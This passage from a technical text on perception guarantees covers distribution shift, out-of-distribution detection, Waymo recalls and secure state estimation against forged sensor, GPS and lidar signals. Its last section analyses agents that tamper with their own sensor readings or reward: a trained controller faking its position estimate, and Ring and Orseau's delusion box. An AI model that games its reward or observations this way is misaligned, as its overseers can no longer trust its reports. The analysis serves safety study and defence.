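The probabilities of states and environment factors can change even when the sensor h still produces the same image from the same scene. For example, if an airport extends its hours into the evening, the camera records more dusk scenes. The new data are then no longer exchangeable with the calibration data, so a conformal bound loses its guarantee. A worst-case bound over S and E still holds as long as the new scenes lie inside S and E.

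A scratched lens or a different camera changes h, the way scenes produce readings. This breaks exchangeability. It also invalidates worst-case bounds and sensor-model proofs, because both describe the old sensor. The same image may now belong to a different state, as in the earlier example of a camera mounted further out along the wing.

Changing a system's controller also changes the conditions the system encounters. New steering gains take an aircraft to different positions, and pedestrians react differently to a car that drives more boldly. The update therefore breaks exchangeability between data collected before and after it. Engineers also have to prove a perception contract's correctness again for the new controller, but conformance still holds if it was established for every state in S.

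### Reweight the old samples

When engineers know how much more often each kind of scene now occurs, they can correct the old calibration instead of repeating it. In weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, each calibration image gets the weight

w = new probability of its scene / old probability of its scene.

The bound is the smallest r for which the images with errors of at most r have at least a fraction 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new image, whose unknown error counts as infinite.

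In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 calibration images are from daytime and 100 are from dusk. All the daytime errors and 80 of the dusk errors are below 0.5 m. The other 20 dusk errors are 1.0 m, 1.1 m and so on up to 2.9 m. For α = 0.05, the ordinary bound is the 951st smallest error, which is below 0.5 m. Then the airport extends its hours, and half of all images come from dusk. A fifth of the dusk images have errors of 1 m or more, so the ordinary bound now fails for at least 10% of all images.

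The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for daytime and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for dusk. The calibration images weigh 1,000 in total, and a new dusk image adds 5. At most 5% of the total weight of 1,005, or 50.25, may lie above the bound. The new image counts for 5 of this, which leaves enough for nine dusk images. The bound is therefore the tenth largest error, 2.0 m.

Weighting the images widens the bound and makes it depend on fewer of them. A common measure of the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 360 here instead of 1,000.

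Weighting fails for scenes that the engineers never sampled. If the old probability of snow was zero, a snowy image has infinite weight and the bound is infinite. Rare scenes cause the same problem. If dusk made up 0.1% of the old images, each dusk image would weigh 500, and a new dusk image would carry about a third of the total weight. An infinite bound is useless but correct. A program that estimates the ratio may instead extrapolate and assign snow a moderate weight, which produces a finite bound that is not guaranteed to hold.

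The method also assumes that errors within each kind of scene stay the same. Weights computed from images alone cannot correct for a camera that has moved on the wing, because the same images may occur as often as before but now correspond to different true positions.

Engineers usually have to estimate the weights, for instance by training a classifier to distinguish old images from new ones and converting its probabilities into ratios. Jonkers and Ziegel (2026), in *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts*, give each estimated weight a lower and an upper limit. To find the worst case for a proposed bound, they set the weights of all errors larger than the bound to their upper limits and the other weights to their lower limits. If each weight in the dusk example could be 20% too high or too low, the bound for a dusk image would rise from 2.0 to 2.4 m.

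Three versions of the method were tested on artificial data with a coverage target of 90%. Under the new conditions, coverage was 83% to 88% without weights, 91% to 94% with estimated weights, and 95% to 97% when the method also allowed for errors in those weights. The limits on the weights must hold for all of them jointly. In the experiments, these limits came from a fitted model, so their actual confidence only approaches the stated level as the sample grows.

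Jonkers and Ziegel also used real measurements of virus shells for gene therapy, where a design program favours sequences with high predicted quality. Weighting brought coverage back to roughly the target. But when the program favoured these sequences most strongly, a small fraction of the 10,000 calibration sequences received most of the weight, and the results became much less precise.

### Allow for any shift up to a given size

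Sometimes engineers don't know what will change but can limit how much. The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. One such event is that the error exceeds r. If its probability was at most α before a shift of distance at most ρ, it is at most α + ρ afterwards, so

coverage ≥ 1 − α − ρ.

With α = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, coverage falls from 99% to 94% in the worst case, which means six times as many failures.

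Engineers can restore the target by calibrating for a failure rate of α − ρ. A 90% target with ρ = 0.05 requires the 95% bound. With the same ρ, this method cannot meet a 99% target because α − ρ would be negative.

The formula covers every shift of the given size, so it is loose for most of them. In the dusk example, the distance between the old and new mixtures is 0.4, and the formula would guarantee only 55% coverage for a 95% bound. Weighting kept the full 95% because it used the fact that only the share of dusk had changed.

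ρ only needs to limit the change in the distribution of errors, which can be much smaller than the change in the images. For example, a new hangar in the background changes every image but may leave the errors unchanged. But measuring the change in the errors requires labelled images from the new conditions.

Total variation also exaggerates small changes that affect every error. If every error is either 0.30 or 0.50 m and each grows by 1 cm, the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible value, although adding 1 cm to the bound would be enough. A Lévy–Prokhorov set instead allows a fraction ρ of the errors to change arbitrarily while the rest move by at most ε. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting rule for the bound, which Liviu Aolaritei and colleagues derived in 2025. With 999 calibration errors, a 90% target, ρ = 0.05 and ε =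 0.2 m, the bound is the 951st smallest error plus 0.2 m. Without a shift, it would be the 900th smallest error.

Other robust sets limit an f-divergence, which measures how strongly the shift reweights the old probabilities. Some, such as those based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, exclude any error that had zero probability before the shift.

### Generate errors for the condition observed now

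A large allowance for shift can make a bound too wide to use, so Rahaman and colleagues first bring the calibration data closer to current conditions. Their system measures a condition such as traffic density or visibility. A diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples, then generates artificial errors for that condition. Conformal prediction turns these errors into a bound, and a robust correction covers the difference between artificial and real errors. For a runway camera, the measured condition could be the light level.

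They tested the method on predictions of how other vehicles would move. A simulated car had to avoid two others in a two-lane corridor, in ten environments that differed from the original data. The diffusion model trained on five of these environments. For the measured condition, they used how fast the other vehicles moved sideways during a short initial period, and the target was 90% coverage.

When the car followed a plan made once at the start, a bound computed from the old data led to frequent safety violations. A bound computed from artificial errors for the right condition, but without the robust correction, also led to some violations. With the correction, coverage met the target and safety was nearly perfect in all ten environments. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where coverage was too low, so a test without collisions doesn't confirm that the error bound holds.

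Generating 500 to 1,000 samples kept the computing time below 0.5 seconds per step, compared with 0.04 seconds for planning alone. Because artificial samples are not evidence about the new conditions, the guarantee also requires a limit on the distance between artificial and real errors. Rahaman and colleagues estimate it from real data for the same condition, or from neighbouring conditions if they have none. Using data from neighbouring conditions assumes that nothing unusual happens between them, which would be wrong if, for example, glare appears only at certain sun angles.

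### When the new controller causes the shift

A car that plans around a pedestrian keeps a safety radius r around the pedestrian's predicted path, but the radius itself affects how the pedestrian walks. If engineers reduce r, the car drives closer, the pedestrian walks differently, and the data collected with the larger radius no longer justify the smaller one.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, solve this in rounds. In each round the car drives many times with its current plan, and conformal prediction gives the radius q that would have been enough. They assume that a new plan moves the pedestrian's path by at most β times the largest change in the car's commands, and that the commands change by at most L for each metre of radius. With κ = βL, the next radius must satisfy

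r_new ≥ q + κ |r_new − r|.

If q is below r, the smallest solution is r_new = (q + κr)/(1 + κ). With the invented values r = 2 m, q = 0.8 m and κ = 0.5, the next radius is 1.2 m. Reducing the radius straight to 0.8 m would leave no margin for the pedestrian's reaction.

In a simulation with 1,000 runs per round and a 90% target, the radius shrank to about 0.78 m while coverage stayed at the target. When the researchers set the next radius to q without the margin, coverage dropped almost to zero in the early rounds.

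In their other simulation, a quadcopter flew among five others. The radius fell from 8 m to about 1 m, and measured coverage stayed above 90%. Every method, including those without a valid bound, avoided all collisions. The researchers explain that the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions, so an update hardly changed their behaviour.

The proof that the radius converges requires κ below 1/3, but the quadcopter test used 0.6, so the proof does not cover it. The researchers also used the largest of five individual radii, which gives 90% coverage for each of the other quadcopters but, by the union bound, only 50% for all five at once. Each round's guarantee has 95% confidence, so after 20 rounds the permitted 5% failure probabilities add up to 100%, and there is no proven confidence that every radius was valid.

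β is the hardest number to justify. A pedestrian may wait for a car at one speed and step out in front of a slightly slower one. No finite β of a useful size describes such a decision.

### Adjust the bound during operation

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, makes no assumption about the shift. After each estimate the program learns the true value and adjusts the failure rate αₜ that it uses for the next bound:

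αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the bound failed and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. A miss lowers αₜ and widens the next bound. Adding up all the adjustments shows that the share of misses must approach α, because αₜ cannot drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the share after 10,000 images is within one percentage point of 5%, even if someone chooses the images to cause misses.

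This guarantee is a long-run average, so misses can cluster. Suppose an aircraft takes 1,000 images in easy light without a miss. αₜ rises from 0.05 to 0.55, which makes the bound very narrow. If the light then fails, the bound could miss 58 times in a row before αₜ falls below zero and the bound becomes infinite. At one image a second and 5 m/s, the aircraft would taxi 290 m during those misses.

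The program also needs the true state soon after each estimate. An accurate satellite receiver could provide it, but an aircraft that has one may need the camera less. If the true positions arrive only after the run, the method can correct the next run but not the current one.

### What unlabelled images cannot reveal

Images from the new conditions cost little if nobody has to label them. In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), Shai Ben-David and colleagues determined how much such images can reveal about yes-or-no questions, such as whether the aircraft is left of the centreline. For any classifier f in a class H,

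new error of f ≤ old error of f + ½d + λ.

Two classifiers in H may disagree at different rates on old and new images. d is twice the largest such difference over all pairs in H. Measuring disagreement doesn't require the correct labels, so engineers can estimate d from unlabelled images if H is not too complex. λ is the smallest sum of error on old images and error on new images that any single classifier in H achieves.

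To prove the bound, let f* be the classifier that achieves λ. On new images, f can be wrong only where f* is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often on new images than on old ones, and on old images they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

λ depends on the labels of the new images. Suppose a repair leaves the camera's picture mirrored, on a runway that looks the same from both sides, and the aircraft is left of the line as often as right. The old and new images then have the same distribution, so d = 0. A classifier that was always right before is now always wrong. Any classifier that gives the right answer for an old image gives the wrong one for the identical new image, so λ = 1. Without the mirroring, the engineers would have exactly the same unlabelled images and λ would be 0, so no calculation from those images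 can tell the two cases apart.

Some training methods learn a representation in which old and new images look alike. This reduces d, but Han Zhao and colleagues showed in 2019 that it can increase λ.

### Can a program recognise unfamiliar inputs?

A system that can't guarantee its estimates in new conditions could at least detect that the conditions are new and stop. Researchers call the detection step out-of-distribution detection. The system usually has only familiar images to learn from, because unfamiliar ones are by definition missing from its training data.

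Zhen Fang and colleagues studied when a program can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They call the task learnable if, given enough familiar data, the program's error approaches the lowest that its class of models allows, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are. This requires a single model that does as well as possible on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

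No model can always accept familiar inputs and reject unfamiliar ones when the two kinds overlap. A dim grey image could show dusk, which is familiar, or smoke, which is not. The model will be wrong if it accepts the image and it shows smoke, or if it rejects the image and it shows dusk. The better choice depends on how common smoke is, which can't be estimated from the training data because they contain no smoke.

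Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be unlearnable even without any overlap, for instance when there are infinitely many possible inputs and the class of models has limited capacity. They found exceptions, such as when the set of possible inputs is finite and the network is flexible enough. Digital images are finite in number, but even the taxiing camera's images, with 128 grey values each, have about 10³⁰⁸ possibilities, so this exception doesn't guarantee success with a realistic amount of data. In 2024 they extended the theory to the scores researchers commonly use to compare detectors, and again found both impossibility results and special cases where detection is learnable.

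In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Yucen Lily Li and colleagues criticised the usual detectors, which rely on the uncertainty or internal features of a network trained for another task. A network that estimates position may use only the painted lines, so it can be confident about a runway covered in ash as long as the lines are visible.

When a shift is small, no detector can flag many more single images than it did before. If the distribution of images shifts by a total-variation distance ρ, the probability of any event, including an alarm, changes by at most ρ. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can therefore flag at most 6% of images after a shift of 0.05.

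One method, based on work by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, accumulates evidence over many images through a series of bets against exchangeability. It ranks each new image by how unusual it is among the earlier ones. It starts with a stake of 1, which it multiplies by 5 whenever an image ranks in the most unusual 5% and by about 0.79 otherwise. If the images are exchangeable, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If 30% of images now rank that high, the stake typically reaches 100 after about 15 images. Successive images from one run are not exchangeable, so an aircraft would have to use one image per run and would need about 15 runs.

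### Monitor the operating domain

Engineers can avoid part of the detection problem by measuring conditions with other instruments. A clock, a light meter and a rain sensor can show whether the aircraft is inside the operating domain without interpreting the camera image. These instruments must measure the factors that define the domain. When Li, Yang and colleagues shrank the domain of their landing system, the safe light levels depended on the angle of the sun, so a light meter alone would not be enough. Engineers must also allow for measurement error. If the light meter can be wrong by 0.05 and the domain's lower light limit is 0.6, the alarm must sound when the reading falls to 0.65.

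The total failure rate has to include the monitor's failures. Suppose 2% of runs leave the domain, the monitor misses a tenth of these, and the error bound fails in 1% of runs inside the domain. The total failure rate is then at most about 1.2%, provided that the response to an alarm is safe. The 10% miss rate has to come from tests outside the domain, so it covers only the kinds of conditions that someone thought to test. The monitor has no instrument for a factor that nobody listed, such as volcanic ash.

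An alarm must also come early enough. A car at 40 mph that brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet road needs about 40 m to stop, so it has to recognise a flooded lane from further away than that.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, faced this hazard in 2026. Its filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers up to 3,791 vehicles that, on faster roads, may slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that may be impassable. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that an empty car encountered a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April, and that Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day. In effect, Waymo shrank the operating domain while it worked on a repair.

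The software had detected the water, so an alarm for unfamiliar inputs would not have solved the problem by itself. It is unclear from the filing whether the software misjudged the depth or responded wrongly to a correct estimate. The regulator's estimate that 100% of the vehicles had the defect means that they all ran the same software, not that every car was certain to drive into a flood.

The other recall concerned cars that had entered freeway construction zones after passing ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo wrote in its June filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. The 2 July version has the same wording. Of these two causes, only the failure to recognise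 the zone is a perception error.

Waymo resumed freeway service in the summer. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that California banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November, after three of them entered closed construction zones in Burlingame on separate occasions. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the US and filed another recall. It reported no collisions or injuries from the incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

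The single entry "freeway construction zone" in a list of conditions covers many arrangements of cones, signs and closed lanes. The repeat incidents show that cars that handled some of these arrangements could still fail on others. The incidents don't establish a failure rate, because the reports don't include the number of zones that the cars handled correctly. They also don't prove a distribution shift, because similar zones may have been in Waymo's data all along.

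A further recall in November followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, and then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. If a test set contains only single scenes, a car could pass one with an officer giving directions and another with no officer in sight, without ever being tested on the two in sequence.

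## Recover the state when some sensors are attacked

A robustness certificate applies only if an attacker's changes to an image stay within a set bound. But an attacker who controls a sensor, or the cable connecting it to the computer, can replace its readings with anything, so no bound on a single sensor holds. A vehicle with several sensors can still compare their readings.

### Three sensors and a median

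Suppose three sensors measure the taxiing aircraft's crosstrack position, each to within 0.5 m (the numbers are invented). The aircraft is at 2 m. Two sensors report 1.7 and 2.4 m, and an attacker makes the third report 9 m. The median is 2.4 m. Whatever value the attacker chooses, the median stays within the range of the two unattacked sensors' readings, so it is within 0.5 m of the truth. The average would be 4.4 m, and the attacker could shift it by any amount.

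If two sensors report 2 m and 9 m and an attacker has forged one of them, either reading could be the false one. Every method is then wrong by at least 3.5 m, half the gap between the readings, in one of the two cases.

Two sensors can still reveal an attack. Readings from unattacked sensors differ by at most 1 m, so a larger gap proves that at least one reading is wrong. A forged reading within 1 m of the genuine one goes undetected, but it can't do much harm, because the average of the two is still within 1 m of the truth.

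### Remove any 2q sensors

Secure state estimation extends this reasoning to states with several variables and to sensors that measure different things. Suppose an attacker can forge the readings of at most q sensors, and the engineer knows q but not which sensors are forged. A system is k-sparse observable if its readings still determine its state after any k sensors are removed. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) proves that in a linear system without noise, the state can be recovered despite q forged sensors exactly when the system is 2q-sparse observable.

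To see why the condition is enough, suppose two states can each explain the same readings with at most q sensors attacked. Across both explanations, at most 2q sensors are attacked. The remaining sensors are not attacked in either explanation, so they would give the same readings in both states. By the condition, these sensors determine the state, so the two states are the same.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose two different states produce the same readings on all but 2q of the sensors. Split those 2q sensors into two groups of q. If the aircraft is in the first state, the attacker can replace one group's readings with those it would give in the second state. The readings then fit both the first state with one group forged and the second state with the other group forged, so no method can tell which state the aircraft is in.

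The theorem rules out recovery when an attacker controls half of the sensors or more, because removing twice that number leaves none.

A majority of unattacked sensors isn't always enough to recover the state, though. Suppose an aircraft has a camera, a lidar and a satellite receiver that measure its position, and two compasses that measure its heading. Its speed and steering commands are known. If any two sensors are removed, at least one position sensor remains, and the change in its readings also gives the heading. The state can therefore still be recovered when one sensor is forged. But an attacker who shifts the readings of two position sensors by 3 m can make the aircraft appear 3 m to one side of its true position. Even ten more compasses wouldn't reveal the shift, because they measure only heading.

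### The link to error-correcting codes

A simple error-correcting code sends each bit three times, so the receiver can correct one wrong copy by majority vote. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) treats a set of sensors as such a code. Each sensor's readings over a period form one symbol, and the symbols from all the sensors form a word. In a k-sparse observable system, any k sensors can be removed and the remaining readings still distinguish every pair of states. The words for two different states must therefore differ in at least k + 1 symbols.

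Any code with this distance can detect up to k wrong symbols and correct up to k/2. In one example, five sensors are 3-sparse observable, and two states produce the same reading only at sensor 1. If sensors 2 and 3 match the first state while sensors 4 and 5 match the second, either pair could be forged. The system can therefore correct only one forged sensor, though it can detect up to three.

*On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) proves the same relation, that a system can correct q errors exactly when it can detect 2q. A system that can stop safely when it detects an attack therefore needs less redundancy than one that must keep running.

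Papers count sensors differently when they define sparse observability. Shoukry and Tabuada count the sensors removed, as do Lee and colleagues, who call the property "redundant observability". A shorter conference paper by Mishra and colleagues counts the sensors kept. Three sensors that measure the same number are 2-sparse observable by the first convention and 1-sparse observable by the second. One line of the longer paper by Mishra and colleagues misstates the condition for recovery as 2k < θ, where k is the number of forged sensors and θ the number removed. The correct condition is 2k ≤ θ. The printed version would wrongly rule out taking the median of three sensors when one is forged.

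### Noise, nonlinear systems and forged commands

Real sensors are noisy, and a small forgery looks like noise. If the noise has a known limit, Lee and colleagues prove that the error of their estimate is at most a constant times that limit. The constant is large if removing some set of 2q sensors leaves sensors that barely determine the state. It can also be larger than necessary. For three sensors measuring the same number, their formula gives an error bound of at best about 2.4 times the noise limit, whereas taking the median guarantees an error no larger than the limit.

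Mishra and colleagues find the best achievable average error for Gaussian noise, which can be arbitrarily large. An attacker can make the forged sensors always report zero, so that they provide no information. No method can do better in that case than a Kalman filter, the standard estimator for such systems, applied to the honest sensors alone. The guarantee has to assume that the attacker picks the sensors whose loss increases the error most. If three equally noisy sensors each give one reading, averaging two readings instead of three makes the typical error 22% larger.

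Their algorithm reaches this limit. It runs a Kalman filter on every subset that leaves out q sensors, and accepts a subset if its readings differ from the filter's predictions by no more than noise would explain. An accepted subset may include a forged sensor, but only if the forgery barely increases the average error. In a simulation with five sensors, two of them attacked, only one of the ten subsets passed. The attack signals were random, and a careful attacker would be harder to detect. The theorem also covers careful attackers, but only over a "large enough" period. The paper doesn't state how long that is, and an aircraft near the runway's edge may not have enough time.

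An error bound that grows gradually with noise can still affect safety abruptly. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which studies learned controllers in mobile networks, makes this point about safety systems that rely on recovered states. If the taxiing aircraft tolerates an error of 0.5 m, the safety proof no longer holds when the bound rises from 0.49 m to 0.51 m.

Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2015) prove in *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* that the condition on 2q sensors also holds for nonlinear systems without noise. They provide a solver for differentially flat systems, whose state and commands can be calculated from a few recent readings. Many ground and air vehicles are differentially flat.

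The researchers simulated a quadcopter with a satellite receiver and two inertial units, and added a false oscillation to its vertical velocity reading. Without the solver, the attack destabilised the quadcopter at two corners of its square route. With the solver, the error in vertical velocity was around 0.01 m/s and the quadcopter completed the route. The solver took 16.1 milliseconds on average, and the position controller needs a new estimate every 20 milliseconds, but the average doesn't guarantee that every calculation finishes in time. The researchers also had to allow small mismatches between the readings and the model, which the theorem doesn't cover because it assumes no noise.

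An attacker might also forge the commands to the motors. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) extends the theorem to r forged commands and q forged sensors. After any 2q sensors are removed, the remaining ones must still determine the state, even if any 2r commands are unknown. Fewer than half of the sensors can be forged, but some systems can tolerate an attacker forging every command. For example, if enough sensors measure each state variable directly, the estimator doesn't need to know the commands.

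### Searching for the honest sensors

The proofs suggest ignoring each possible set of forged sensors in turn until the remaining readings agree. With 5 forged sensors among 15, there are 3,003 sets to try, and with 10 among 30 there are about 30 million. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every system.

*On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021) proves that checking the condition and recovering the state both take only polynomial time when every eigenvalue of A has geometric multiplicity 1. An eigenvector is a pattern of state variables that the dynamics only scale, and here each eigenvalue has just one such pattern. The condition can then be checked by counting the sensors that respond to each pattern and confirming that every count exceeds 2q. In the aircraft example, the only pattern is a constant sideways shift.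 Three sensors respond to it, so q can be 1 but not 2.

Lee and colleagues reduce the search by choosing how many sensors to leave out at a time, anywhere from q to 2q, where q is the maximum number of attacked sensors. Suppose 15 sensors all measure the same number without noise, and up to 7 are forged. Leaving out 7 at a time gives 6,435 subsets to test, while leaving out 14 gives only 15, each with a single sensor's reading. The true value is the one that disagrees with at most 7 sensors, because a false value would disagree with all the honest sensors, of which there are at least 8.

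A satisfiability modulo theory (SMT) solver uses failed guesses to rule out others. One part of the program guesses which sensors are attacked, and another checks whether the remaining readings fit a single state. If they don't, the second part searches for a small group of sensors whose readings contradict each other. At least one sensor in the group must be attacked, so the first part never again guesses that they are all unattacked. Smaller groups rule out more combinations. In an example from Mishra and colleagues, three sensors allow eight combinations of attacked and unattacked. Finding that at least one of the three is attacked excludes one combination, while finding that sensor 3 is attacked excludes four.

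In their tests with 15 sensors, 5 of them attacked, this search was about ten times as fast as trying every subset, not counting the time they spent running Kalman filters on all subsets beforehand. The tenfold gain is not guaranteed. For noiseless systems, Shoukry and colleagues prove that learning from small contradictions limits the search to 105 rounds if 7 of 15 sensors may be forged, compared with 16,384 for a solver that excludes one guess at a time. If 5 may be forged, the limits are almost the same, at 5,005 and 4,944 rounds respectively.

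### Count causes, not sensors

All these results assume that at most q sensors are forged and that the attacker doesn't switch sensors during the period used for one estimate. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) defends the second assumption by arguing that taking over a sensor usually takes long compared with that period. If an attacker can switch quickly, q has to include every sensor forged at any time during the period.

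The limit on q is harder to justify, because it depends on what the sensors have in common. The theorem treats faults and attacks alike, so a perception network counts as unattacked only while its error stays within its stated bound. If one object pushes two networks past their bounds, they count as two attacked sensors, even if nobody intended it. In 2021, Yulong Cao and colleagues designed objects, such as a traffic cone with a subtly altered shape, that both the camera and lidar networks of a driving system failed to detect, so a vote between the two networks would have wrongly confirmed that the road was clear.

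Suppose each of two sensors fails with probability 0.0001. If the failures are independent, both fail together with probability 0.0001² = 0.00000001. Reliability engineers call the fraction of each sensor's failures that have a shared cause the beta factor. If it is 1%, the probability that both fail is about 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001, a hundred times higher. Adding a third sensor doesn't help if it shares the cause.

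The beta factor is hard to measure because failures are rare. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 300 failures, none of them shared, to show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of failures are shared. At a failure rate of 0.0001, collecting 300 failures takes about 3 million independent trials.

Engineers can instead account for common causes by putting all the sensors that one cause can affect into the same group. The proof for 2q sensors also works for groups. If at most q groups fail together, the state can be recovered exactly when it remains observable after any 2q groups are removed. Suppose an aircraft has five sensors that each measure its position. If they can only fail independently, the system tolerates two forged sensors. If they are two satellite receivers, two cameras and a lidar, they form three groups, and the system tolerates the failure of any one group. If they are three satellite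 receivers and two cameras, they form only two groups, which is too few to tolerate a failure, because one false satellite signal can make three of the five sensors report the same wrong position.

### Measured attacks and signed signals

Forged satellite signals already affect airliners. OPSGROUP, an association of people who work in flight operations, reported in 2024 that the number of affected flights rose from about 300 a day in January to about 1,500 a day in August. Satellite signals are weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them. Other aircraft systems, such as terrain warning, also use satellite position and time, so one false signal can cause several faults.

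Attackers send extra light into a lidar sensor to create false points or hide real ones. Takami Sato and colleagues tested nine commercial lidars in 2024. They found that the randomly timed pulses of some newer models made it hard to create false objects, but that another attack could still make real objects disappear. In 2025 the same group hid obstacles from the lidar of a car driving at 60 km/h.

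An attacker can interfere with a camera by changing the scene itself with stickers or projected images. In 2025, Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on traffic-sign recognition in commercial cars. Some attacks always worked on particular cars, but most worked much less often than the original papers suggested. One reason was that many cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it once, so an attack meant to hide a sign has to prevent detection for the car's whole approach.

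Authentication lets a receiver check where a signal came from. Europe's Galileo satellites have offered this to all users since July 2025. Each satellite sends its navigation data with a tag computed from a secret key, and releases the key about half a minute later. The receiver recomputes the tag and checks that the key belongs to a series that Galileo has signed. A forger can't produce a valid tag before the key is public. The receiver needs its own roughly correct clock, or it might accept a tag made with a key that was already public.

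The tag protects the content of the message but not its arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its distance to the satellite. An attacker can record genuine signals and retransmit them late. A delay of 10 nanoseconds adds 3 m to the measured distance, which is enough to matter on a runway.

A lidar can authenticate its own light by varying its pulses in a secret pattern and ignoring echoes that don't match. A camera emits no light, so it can't make this check. It can sign its images to prove that nobody altered them on the way to the computer, but an image of a misleading sticker would also have a valid signature.

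Encryption protects data in transit, but it makes attacks on the sensors harder to detect because the estimator receives only encrypted numbers. *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025) solves this problem by revealing only the mismatch between readings and predictions. The method assumes that the state remains observable after any k sensors are removed, which is enough to detect forged readings from up to k sensors but not to correct them.

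### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Carmakers disagree about whether a self-driving car needs more than cameras. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and relies on cameras. Waymo combines cameras with lidar and radar.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued in August 2025 that lidar and radar make a car less safe, because the car can't determine which sensor is right when they disagree. In 2021, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, presented one example in which radar repeatedly lost track of a car braking hard ahead, and another in which it contributed to unnecessary slowing near a bridge. Supporters of cameras also point out that people drive by sight and that cameras cost less.

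The theorem supports part of Musk's argument, since we can't tell which of two disagreeing sensors is wrong. But the disagreement still warns us that one of them is, and removing the radar removes this warning without correcting the camera. The warning's value depends on how the car responds, and a car that brakes on a motorway at every disagreement may cause more collisions than it prevents. Karpathy's examples show that a poor second sensor can do harm, but Tesla selected them and they involved radar, so they are weak evidence against lidar.

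Supporters of using several kinds of sensor argue that sensors based on different physical principles share fewer causes of failure. Lidar provides its own light, and radar works in fog. Several cameras that face the same low sun and feed the same network may fail together, so they belong in one group. In October 2024, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into Tesla's driver assistance after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas, based on 56.7 million miles without a human driver.

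Neither company's record isolates the effect of the sensors. Waymo also uses detailed maps and limits where its cars drive, while most of Tesla's data come from cars with a supervising driver. Extra sensors also don't prevent every failure, since Waymo's software had detected the water before the flooding recall. A better test would run one software team's best camera-only and multi-sensor systems on the same roads and count the hazards each misses. It would also have to record how often the multi-sensor system's camera and lidar miss the same hazard, because this determines how much protection the second sensor adds.

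## Account for a system that can alter its own sensor readings

The forgeries in the last section came from outsiders, but a system's own actions can also change its readings. The guarantees so far assume that actions do not change the sensor h. If an action changes h, calibration data and sensor surrogates no longer apply, just as when a mechanic replaces the camera. Secure state estimation tolerates false readings from at most q sensors, and a system that can alter all its sensors can corrupt more than any useful q.

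Let m be a sensor setting that the system's actions can change, so that o = h_m(s, e). Treating m as one more environment factor and proving an error bound for every m won't give a useful guarantee if the system can make any position produce any image. The half-distance limit then applies to the whole runway, so for positions up to 11 m either side of the centreline, the worst error is at least 11 m, no better than always guessing the centreline. A useful proof has to exclude such settings, and the engineer needs a reason to believe that the system won't choose them.

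The taxiing aircraft's steering law is a fixed formula whose only output is a steering angle, so it does not learn to alter its sensor readings. The problem arises when a system searches for or learns actions that maximise a score that depends on its readings. As an example with invented numbers, suppose engineers train a controller to earn one point for every second in which the estimated position is within 1 m of the centreline. Ordinary steering earns 90 points in 100 seconds, while an action that holds the estimated distance at zero, wherever the aircraft really is, earns 100. Training then favours the false reading, although nobody intended it.

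### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this problem with an imaginary "delusion box," which applies a function d to each observation from an inner environment before the agent receives it. At first, d leaves every observation unchanged, but the agent can replace d with any other function. The box stands for any control an agent may have over its own inputs, so the argument doesn't depend on how the agent gets that control.

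The agents are idealised. They consider every computable environment that fits their observations so far, and no real computer could run them. Ring and Orseau compare four, which differ in what they maximise:

- A reinforcement-learning agent maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of each observation.
- A goal-seeking agent maximises its chance of observing that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves the value.
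- A prediction-seeking agent maximises the number of observations it predicts correctly.
- A knowledge-seeking agent maximises what it learns about its environment.

The reinforcement-learning agent can set its reward to 1 permanently. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

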